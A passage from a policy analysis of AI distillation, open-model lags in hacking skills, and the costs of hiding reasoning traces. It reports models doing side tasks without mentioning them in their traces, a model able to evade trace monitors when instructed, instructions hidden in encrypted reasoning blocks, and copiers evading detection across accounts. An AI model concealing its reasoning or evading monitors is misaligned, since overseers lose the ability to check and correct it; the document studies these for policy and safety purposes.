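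The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model roughly level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2.

The choice of tests explains some of this spread. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and an easy test leaves the stronger model little room to score higher. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It also warns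 that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies to run open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's scores.

K3 seems to have narrowed the gap. It scored 158 on Epoch's index, compared with 163 for Claude Fable 5, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank. K3's score is about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released only three months earlier.

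Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October. It scored 11 points higher than K3 on a different index, run by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). K3 had ranked third on that index in July, but K3.1 Pro entered in fourth place, presumably because closed models had improved too. Moonshot had released its weights by late November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

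### The gap in hacking skills

The table includes the estimates for cyber skills. Where an evaluator matched an open model to an older closed one, the lag is the time between their releases.

| Evaluator | Open model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
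| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI had earlier found that open models released in the first nine months of 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities, so by its count the gap has narrowed. Epoch's October figure for a newer model is no lower than AISI's July figure, but the two groups use different tests.

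A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill, because closed models improved so quickly in 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 and GLM-5.2 on the same ExploitBench test that OpenAI used in its distillation experiment. The next table compares their scores with those of OpenAI's two student models after reinforcement learning, two closed models that CAISI tested, and GPT-6 Astra. The testers used different setups, so small differences in score mean little.

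| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | Public |
| OpenAI's student trained on summaries | 26 | Private |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | Public |
| OpenAI's student trained on full traces | 36 | Private |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | Private |
| Mythos Preview | 57 | Private |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | Private |

K3's hacking skill falls between that of OpenAI's two students, so anyone who can run K3 already has access to roughly the skill that full traces gave OpenAI's student, without collecting any traces. But K3 is far less capable than Astra. OpenAI also hasn't said how large its student was, and a laboratory that trained a model of K3's size on Astra's traces might gain far more from them than OpenAI's student did.

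In the government tests, K3 never gained full control of the program through any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the institutes take as a sign that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

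*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, likewise found K3 well ahead of earlier open models. Irregular reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model could do so at the end of 2025, and closed models first did in early 2026. Irregular thinks open models now lack reliability over long operations more than they lack basic security knowledge. In OpenAI's experiment, training on full traces also worked best for this kind of skill, so the hidden text is most likely to contain something open models don't yet have in this area.

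In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made it pointless to debate limits on Anthropic's strongest model. Test results from July suggest his claim was premature, since GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. His case became stronger in October, when Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

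Mythos Preview came out in April. At Epoch's lag of six to seven months, an open model with similar hacking skills would have been due in October or November, which is when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's hacking skills. According to China Daily, the company removed security-related data from parts of the training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this restriction.

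Leaving a skill out of training should be a more lasting safeguard than adding refusals, because retraining can't bring out a skill the model never learned. But K3.1 Pro kept most of the skill, and a user could strengthen it with further training. Other developers also don't have to follow Moonshot's example.

### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. The test didn't check whether the answers were right, so it shows weaker safeguards but not greater skill. AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other fields.

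General science tests are a rough guide to how far open models trail in biology. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond. On FrontierScience, a harder set of physics, chemistry and biology problems, it scored 74.5% to Mythos Preview's 83.0%. Both gaps are much smaller than the gap on ExploitBench. If dangerous biological work depends mostly on knowledge, open models may be closer to the frontier there than in hacking. But neither test measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so the scores can't be converted into a lag in months.

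### Open models as teachers

The developer of an open-weight reasoning model can't hide its traces from people who run it themselves, because their own computers generate every token. Users can see the traces of GLM-5.3, K3, K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro this way, and can choose among three levels of reasoning effort in GLM-5.3, according to Z.ai's model card. Anyone can use these models as teachers without creating fake accounts or having a provider detect the copying.

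Open-weight models remove most of a small group's reason to want hidden traces. Training on R1's traces improved Zhang and colleagues' student models about as much as training on reconstructed traces did, and today's open models are far stronger than R1. A laboratory near the frontier, however, gains little from an open model that is no better than its own. Concealment therefore matters mainly for the few laboratories trying to overtake the best open models. These laboratories are also the ones that take the first of the two steps.

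### How much of the progress comes from distillation?

The American agencies that issued September's joint advisory consider distillation the core of how Chinese companies develop models. CNAS also thinks it matters greatly. It argues that because these companies compete fiercely with each other, investing so much in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help. CNAS adds that some Chinese researchers talk as if their industry depends on distillation, and that China has few counterparts to the American firms that sell expert-written training data.

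These arguments show that distillation is worth the money, but it costs very little. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, it would make sense for a company to buy outputs even if they improved its model only slightly.

CNAS also makes an argument from the volume of text collected, which is strong for MiniMax but weak for DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the three companies Anthropic accused in February had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even if this were divided among the three, it would far exceed DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1, which Epoch estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. But the shares were very unequal. At the average exchange length, MiniMax would have collected more than 100 billion tokens, while DeepSeek, with less than 1% of the exchanges, would have collected between 1 and 4 billion, less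 than R1's fine-tuning set.

Others are less sure that distillation contributes so much. Lambert's Interconnects post on the subject is titled "The distillation panic". Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want sanctions on the companies but concede that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed". They say another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and don't always improve the result. SCSP accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains, and says test scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

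The companies credit their own work. Moonshot said a new architecture and better training methods had raised K3's computing efficiency by 250%, according to Xinhua. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, but he gave no details of how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot did not respond when CyberScoop asked about the claim. Even if the efficiency figure is right, Moonshot could also have distilled Fable.

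Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 has the same problem. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training on text. Z.ai presents the gains as its own achievement, but post-training is also when a developer would use another model's solutions and grades, as Anthropic says Z.ai (Zhipu) did.

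DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence that a laboratory can catch up without access to hidden traces. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. OpenAI had hidden o1's traces since launching it four months earlier, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied them from the API, though it may have trained on OpenAI's answers.

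By November 2025, the gap had grown to about 9 points. Anthropic had started hiding its traces that May, which may have contributed, but American companies were also training with far more computing power. K3 later cut the gap to 5 points while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all hiding their traces. The July campaign against OpenAI probably came too late to help K3, since the first activity OpenAI found was only 15 days before K3's launch.

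K3's pattern of strengths is also ambiguous evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly on ExploitBench. American safeguards could have this effect if they let a copier collect many examples of ordinary programming but few of hacking. CNAS reports similarly that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. It concedes that a company with limited resources could produce the same pattern just by concentrating on the most useful skills.

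Distillation probably gives these companies real help with coding and long tasks, where they have concentrated their efforts, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main source of their progress. Hidden traces must account for even less of that progress, because most of the reported copying used visible answers, grades and agents' actions.

### The limit set by chips

All of these companies need computing power, and China has much less of it than the United States. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed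 its capacity.

Distillation eases Chinese developers' shortage of chips. CNAS points out that the teacher model generates the training text on American chips, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work. Hiding traces reverses some of this saving, because a laboratory that can't copy a method has to discover it through reinforcement learning, which takes many attempts at every problem. Hiding traces should therefore delay a laboratory more when it is short of chips, and export controls and hidden traces should reinforce each other.

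Chinese laboratories have found ways around the controls. Just Security describes smuggled chips, rented foreign computing and researchers who carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit the renting. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times in November said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

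Slower releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose each of a developer's models is five months behind the frontier when released. If the developer releases a model every six months, its best model is between 5 and 11 months behind, or 8 on average. If it releases one every twelve months, its best model is between 5 and 17 months behind, or 11 on average. Releases from other developers could offset some of that three-month increase, but the rule applies to Chinese companies generally. The rule does not affect weights that are already public.

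### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Outsiders can't train a Chinese model with and without the distilled text, so CNAS recommends closer study of what Chinese developers say to each other and of the resellers who supply them, alongside small experiments. Z.ai's statement about GLM-5.3 suggests an easier way to make the full comparison. If all the gains came from post-training, a researcher with the base model would only have to repeat that stage, though they would still need Z.ai's training data. A watermark couldn't replace this comparison because it doesn't show how much a model learned from the marked text.

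The next generation of Chinese models could also provide evidence. If hidden traces have been leaking and the leaks matter, these models should improve more slowly now that OpenAI has fixed most of its leaks. But OpenAI published the results of its repairs on 20 November, the day after the chip rule took effect, so a slowdown in 2027 could have either cause. Comparing skills might help to tell the causes apart, because a chip shortage should slow progress on every skill, while losing access to traces should slow it most on long tasks such as those in cyber operations.

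## What do concealment and access controls cost?

Companies hide reasoning traces to stop copiers, but this also hides them from honest users. A customer whose agent makes a mistake can't read the reasoning behind it, and an outside researcher can't check how openly the model reasons. Copiers can still collect answers, grades and agents' actions, so providers add access controls such as identity checks, bans and refusals. These controls also hinder honest customers, though the companies have published few figures on how often.

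### Finding out what an agent did wrong

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space and the agent deletes a folder of invoices. The log shows the command. The full trace might show that the agent mistook the folder for temporary files because of its name, or that it recognised the invoices and deleted them anyway. A summary such as "Removed unneeded files" fits either explanation. Clearer folder names would prevent a misunderstanding, but an agent that knowingly deletes invoices shouldn't be running at all.

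O’Shei points out that a faulty process also runs longer when nobody can see it going wrong. McCanna (2026) describes the effect on record-keeping in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*. He opened the logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves on the user's computer. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found only a 600-character encrypted string. Users can still record the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, but McCanna warns them not to promise anyone an audit trail before they understand that the logs contain no readable reasoning. He adds that getting the full reasoning text requires an enterprise agreement with Anthropic.

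Hiding the trace limits customers' ability to diagnose an agent's mistakes more than their ability to prevent them, because they can still see its commands and require a person to approve every deletion. O'Shei also concedes that traces aren't completely reliable. Customers who need to read the reasoning can switch to an open-weight model if they can accept a less capable one. Concealment therefore pushes some honest customers towards models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

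### Secrets in blocks that customers can't read

Developers often post records of their agents' work online, including encrypted blocks of reasoning. For *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) collected 315,320 such blocks from public repositories and decoded them using a flaw that they reported to the providers. They found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information, about one item per 574 blocks. Those from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

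A developer can delete a password from the readable part of a log but cannot check the encrypted part for it. In some cases, the model had added personal information from its memory that never appeared in the user's input. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide instructions in an encrypted block, where a developer who reused the log could not detect them.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, acknowledges that customers who inspect a transcript can't see any private information in its hidden reasoning blocks. On several of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can now use it. This restriction protects shared logs as long as it works, but developers can avoid relying on it by deleting the blocks before they share a log.

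Protecting the blocks creates extra work for developers. Many applications shorten old parts of a conversation to save money, or change the agent's tools partway through a job. Copiers have used edits like these to extract reasoning, so for its newest models Anthropic checks whether anything before a block has changed. If it has, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. Without its earlier reasoning, the model can use significantly more output tokens. The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but for the other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts.

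### What outside researchers can't check

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that readable traces give people an unusual chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave. They also warned that this chance could be lost if further training makes traces less readable or less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. They wanted developers to measure how well monitoring works and consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

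When traces are hidden, outsiders have to trust the developer's measurements. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what AI vendors let others observe, describes monitoring by OpenAI's customers as structurally limited because they see only summaries. It rates Anthropic's reasoning output as giving regulators a partial view.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) shows what researchers can learn from full traces. It compares OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with a version that has more control over what it writes in its trace. Both were given side tasks along with problems in mathematics, coding and physics. The modified model tended to do the side tasks without mentioning them in its trace, even when it hadn't been told to hide them. When the researchers told it to hide them, its monitorability score often fell to almost zero.

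This test wouldn't work properly on summaries, because when a summary leaves out a side task, the reader can't tell whether the model omitted it from the trace or the summariser cut it. Researchers can use open-weight models instead, but the results may not hold for the most capable closed models.

Concealment also makes accusations of copying harder to check. Panfilov and colleagues were able to compare traces from Claude Opus with those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 only because they had found a way around the encryption.

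### The case for keeping traces private

OpenAI's reply to these objections is its 2024 argument that traces stay more useful to its own monitors if it has no reason to make them presentable. But even private traces can mislead a monitor. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, and it found no sign that the model was concealing reasoning in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI calls keeping traces monitorable a core goal of its research.

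Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company avoids shaping its hidden traces during training. The company may also monitor the traces for different problems than its customers would. For example, a company worried about sabotage or weapons has little reason to check whether an agent misread the name of an invoice folder.

Publishing every trace would carry risks besides distillation. Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in some hidden traces even though the model had refused the request in its visible answer. Summaries avoid some of this risk, still give customers something to read, and seem to hinder copying. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on full traces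 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so it isn't clear how much the summaries taught it.

Providers could instead give full traces to approved researchers who identify themselves and agree to conditions. This would restore much of the outside scrutiny, but even a small research collection could be worth stealing, since the s1 student model needed only 1,000 traces. A provider could reduce that risk by having researchers study the traces on its own servers. It would still choose who examines them, however, and could withdraw access from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Approved access also would not help the ordinary customer with a missing folder.

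### Controls on who can use a model

Access controls make it harder to collect any kind of output, including the answers and actions that providers can't hide. Toner told the Senate that companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use. The table shows that trade-off for each control.

| Control | What it hinders | Whom it burdens | How copiers get around it |
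|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Opening many accounts under false names | Students, startups and others who face extra checks | Fraudulent accounts and resellers |
| Regional blocks | Direct sales to people and companies in the blocked country | Honest customers there | Resellers in other countries |
| Limits on accounts and resellers | Cheap collection in bulk | Heavy users, and honest customers of a reseller that loses access | Spreading requests over many accounts and platforms |
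| Detection across requests, followed by bans | Coordinated campaigns | Anyone whose honest work looks repetitive | Mixing in unrelated traffic and replacing banned accounts |
| Refusals in dangerous subjects | Learning those subjects from the model | Security teams and scientists | Moving to a provider with weaker refusals |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but resellers provide access anyway. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning such a network therefore also cuts off honest users. A large distillation operation can buy access elsewhere within hours, while a programmer with one cheap subscription may lose access.

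Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited these routes. The routes exist to help people who can't easily pay full price or who need special permission, so the extra checks delay the customers least able to wait. Johnson reports that OpenAI improved its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring after the July campaign.

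The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A startup could match all of these descriptions on the day it launches a popular product, so they are reasonable grounds for investigating an account but not for banning it automatically.

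These controls can work. Anthropic said in October that early evidence showed copiers collecting around 90% to 99% less data. 许 says that this figure refers to reasoning data and that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. But Anthropic can't count what it fails to detect, so the true reduction could be smaller.

Anthropic also says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away copiers, who wanted trillions of tokens. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. 许 reports Anthropic's complaint that the industry has the wrong incentive, because copiers are paying customers and defences are expensive. A provider may therefore do nothing to stop copying.

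### Two people ask for the same proof

Some defences judge each request separately, and others look for campaigns across many requests. OpenAI treats these as two parts of one system. The Frontier Model Forum notes that each copying method it lists also has harmless uses, so even better software couldn't always tell from a single request whether someone is trying to copy a model.

Suppose a mathematician asks a model for a complete proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers of the form 4*n* + 3, and a copier collecting training material sends the same request. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish them, because the text doesn't show what each person will do with the proof. It must therefore either refuse the mathematician or give the copier the proof.

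The provider can learn more from each person's other requests. The mathematician might ask several questions about one step, while the copier requests 10,000 proofs in the same format and never follows up. But if the copier spreads those requests over 2,500 accounts, only four come from each, about the average per account at the peak of the July campaign. The provider then has to work out that the accounts belong together. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing.

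Groups of honest users can send requests that look like a distillation attempt. For example, three hundred students with the same homework may send nearly identical requests from one university network on the same evening. To tell them apart from someone copying the model, the provider has to keep and compare records of what its customers ask, so better detection leaves all customers with less privacy.

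Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are easier to filter one at a time, because few honest customers need a model to repeat its private reasoning word for word. Anthropic says its classifier for these attempts has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, 许 reports. That is low, but the consequences depend on how many requests a customer sends and how rare real attacks are. If 0.1% of honest requests trigger the filter independently of one another, an agent that makes 200 requests during a job has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm:

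> 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a real extraction attempt and the filter catches all of them. Out of a million requests, it would flag 100 from copiers and about 1,000 from honest customers. Blocking individual requests is tolerable at this rate. Banning accounts after one flag would mostly punish honest customers, so it makes sense to wait for repeated attempts. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying.

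Honest customers can also pay for false alarms. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated attacks expensive. A wrongly blocked request costs an individual customer little, but the provider earns money from its mistakes, which weakens its incentive to reduce them further.

### Refusals and silent changes

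Refusing a whole subject can stop a copier even when each request looks ordinary, as Zhipu found when it tried to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable, but it also affects far more work by honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour. The safeguards can slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, including long agent jobs. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may get a chance to review the flagged action, but tasks run through the API stop. The warning gives no error rate, so customers can't estimate how often their legitimate work will be flagged.

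A customer whose request is refused at least knows something has gone wrong. The American agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers to make the collected text less useful. They also say that Chinese developers check the quality of the text they collect to detect such countermeasures. An ordinary business probably doesn't run such checks, so if a provider wrongly suspects it of copying, it may use worse answers for weeks without knowing why.

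Anthropic has used hidden limits for a related purpose. According to Willison, it said it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, when someone used it to develop competing models, but that its interventions against distillation would be visible. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate doesn't show how much of the affected work was legitimate.

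### Sharing data among rivals

A copier banned by one provider may move to a competitor. Companies can respond faster if they share warning signs, such as payment details or request patterns that one of them has already linked to a distillation campaign. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information on preventing distillation. Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud companies and the authorities. The American agencies want the exchange to include services that resell access to many models, because a campaign spread across several platforms may look small on each one.

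American antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on, which complicates such cooperation. Telling a rival that 500 accounts use the same stolen payment card looks like ordinary security work, but agreeing not to serve a particular AI developer could look like a boycott, especially when the companies' terms already forbid customers to build competing models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, recommends official antitrust guidance or a narrow legal safe harbour for this kind of sharing. An existing exemption covers cybersecurity information, but when he wrote in July, Congress had extended it only until 30 September.

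The law also limits what companies can do about a copier they have identified. The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so breaking a provider's terms of service is generally not enough for a case under it. Using false accounts to return after a ban might be enough, so bans can strengthen a later court case even when the copier is back within a day.

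Hiding traces may have a similar legal benefit. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. Sokhansanj thinks the case would be different if copiers obtained full nonpublic reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI's account of the July campaign, published in September, describes that kind of extraction. A provider whose hidden traces were taken may now have a stronger claim than one whose answers were collected in bulk, though it would first have to prove who took the traces.

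## How much delay does concealment buy, and against whom?

For most groups, hiding reasoning traces probably doesn't delay access to a dangerous capability by many months. A well-funded laboratory has other ways to learn, and nearly everyone else can wait for an open-weight model. The delay could still matter, mainly because slowing the laboratory also postpones that open-weight model.

### A formula for the delay

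Suppose a group wants one capability of a new closed model. It would need *V* months to train a student with that capability if the model's traces were visible, and *H* months if they were hidden. After *O* months, an open-weight model has the same capability, and the group can download that instead. *L* is the chance that the traces leak, in which case hiding them achieves nothing. (In the earlier sum for open-weight releases, *L* was the time a laboratory needs to catch up.) The average delay is

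> delay = (1 − *L*) × [min(*H*, *O*) − min(*V*, *O*)]

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The brackets contain the earliest month in which the group gets the capability with traces hidden, minus the earliest month with traces visible.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose *V* = 6, *O* = 9 and *L* = 0.5. If *H* is 7, hiding the traces delays the group by one month when they don't leak, so the average delay is half a month. If *H* is 10, the group does better to download the open model in month 9. That is three months later than with visible traces, so the average delay is a month and a half. The table varies *H* and *O* and keeps *V* and *L* the same.

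| Average delay in months | *O* = 5 | *O* = 9 | *O* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *H* = 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| *H* = 14 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Hiding the traces causes no delay if the open model arrives in month 5, before the group could have finished copying. If the open model arrives in month 9, raising *H* from 10 to 14 does not increase the delay.

The conflicting experiments leave *H* uncertain. Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics results suggest that it is barely larger than *V*, because reinforcement learning closed most of the gap between students. OpenAI's security tests suggest that a real gap remains. In the invented example, that disagreement is the difference between 0.5 and 1.5 months. Neither experiment measured how long the weaker student would take to catch up, so nobody can yet give a measured value for *H*. *L* is also hard to estimate, because traces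 leaked in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI published its repairs only in November.

### What the formula leaves out

The result is an average that no group experiences. With *H* = 10, the delay is three months if the traces stay hidden and zero if they leak, so a software company that needs a month to repair a flaw can't rely on the average of a month and a half.

The formula also assumes that every leak happens on the first day. If the traces leak after two months, the group needs another six to copy the capability and finishes in month 8. That is two months later than if the traces had been visible from the start, so even hiding them temporarily delays the group.

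The formula leaves out money. Representative Pat Harrigan, who is sponsoring a bill on distillation, worries more about cost than time. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes Harrigan's view that China may be content to stay 6 to 12 months behind if copying costs 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. Hiding traces might make copying more expensive without changing when a rich laboratory catches up.

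A month of delay also matters more when AI is improving quickly. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from an American think tank, cites a British government estimate that the capabilities of leading models now double every four months, down from every eight months. At the faster rate, a delay of a month and a half leaves a group about 30% further behind on whatever scale the estimate uses, and a delay of half a month leaves it about 9% further behind. At the slower rate, a month and a half would leave it about 14% further behind.

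Representative George Whitesides, the bill's other sponsor, argues that every month gained is a month to build safeguards. This is true of hacking, where software makers can use new models to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same models. But if nobody repairs the flaws in that time, the delay only postpones the attacks.

Some research on nuclear proliferation suggests that trying to delay a country's nuclear progress can also motivate it to try harder. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, examines Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also prompted a secret weapons programme that had brought Iraq close to a nuclear capability ten years later. Hiding reasoning traces is far milder than bombing a reactor, but it does give a laboratory a reason to invest in its own reinforcement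 learning, and a laboratory that has done so will lose less the next time a provider hides something.

R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states can build gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without foreign help. He therefore thinks governments should rely less on denying them technology and more on reducing their reasons for wanting a bomb. This advice only partly applies to AI. A government might agree to restrain its laboratories in return for something, but nobody can negotiate with every criminal who can download a model, so delay may be most of what is available against criminals.

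### Four kinds of group

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copied model's abilities depend partly on the copier's computing power and how many outputs it can collect. Groups differ greatly in both. The inputs in this table are again invented, but their order reflects those differences.

| Group | *V* | *H* | *O* | *L* | Average delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed laboratory | 5 | 6 to 8 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
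| Small company | 7 | 8 to 12 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Criminal group able to fine-tune | 8 | 12 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Person who only downloads models | Never | Never | 9 | Irrelevant | 0 |

A state-backed laboratory, or a company with similar resources, has the most ways around concealment. It can reconstruct traces from answers, use the teacher as a grader and run its own reinforcement learning, all of which keep *H* close to *V*. It can also afford the largest extraction campaigns, which raises *L*. It can start quickly too. According to CNAS, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The main limit on such a developer is probably a shortage of chips.

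Concealment may delay small companies for longer, because they can't afford much reinforcement learning and won't buy stolen traces if they want to obey the law and keep good relations with their suppliers. But few small companies want a dangerous capability. Most want a cheaper model for customer service or programming, so delaying them does little for security unless they make hacking tools or plan to publish their model's weights.

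The criminal group matters more. It can fine-tune a model but not run reinforcement learning at scale, so the dispute over whether reinforcement learning closes the gap hardly affects it. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's student model trained on summaries did clearly worse on both cyber tests than the one trained on full traces, so summaries alone would be a poor substitute for such a group. The group could get access to a model easily enough through resellers. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* describes a congressional report that found top listings for resold Claude access with 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of the official price. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large reseller, lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses.

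Concealment adds only a limited delay for criminals, because they copy slowly even with full traces. To gain anything from copying, they would have to collect the text, rent the hardware and train a student model that beats the best free model, all before the next free model appears. In the invented example, they would finish only a month before that release, so a group that can wait a month has little reason to copy.

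A person who only downloads models never trains on a trace, so the formula gives a delay of zero. But the formula treats *O* as fixed, and slowing the laboratory that would publish the open model raises *O* for everyone. This indirect delay is the best argument for concealment, since people who only download models are by far the largest group and have the fewest alternatives.

However, the public gets access as soon as the first laboratory publishes. Suppose two laboratories would publish equally good models in months 9 and 10, and hiding traces delays the first until month 12 but doesn't affect the second. The public then waits one extra month instead of three. To delay access longer, concealment has to slow every laboratory that is close to the frontier and willing to publish, including any that relies on its own research.

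### How other measures compare

Governments and companies have at least four other ways to slow the spread of a dangerous capability.

| Measure | What it withholds | Whom it delays most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace concealment | The model's working | Copiers who can't do much reinforcement learning | Answers, grades and agents' actions stay visible, and traces leak |
| Securing the weights | The model itself | States and other skilled thieves | A single theft is enough |
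| Limiting who may use a model | All its outputs | Everyone without approval | A competitor may sell something similar |
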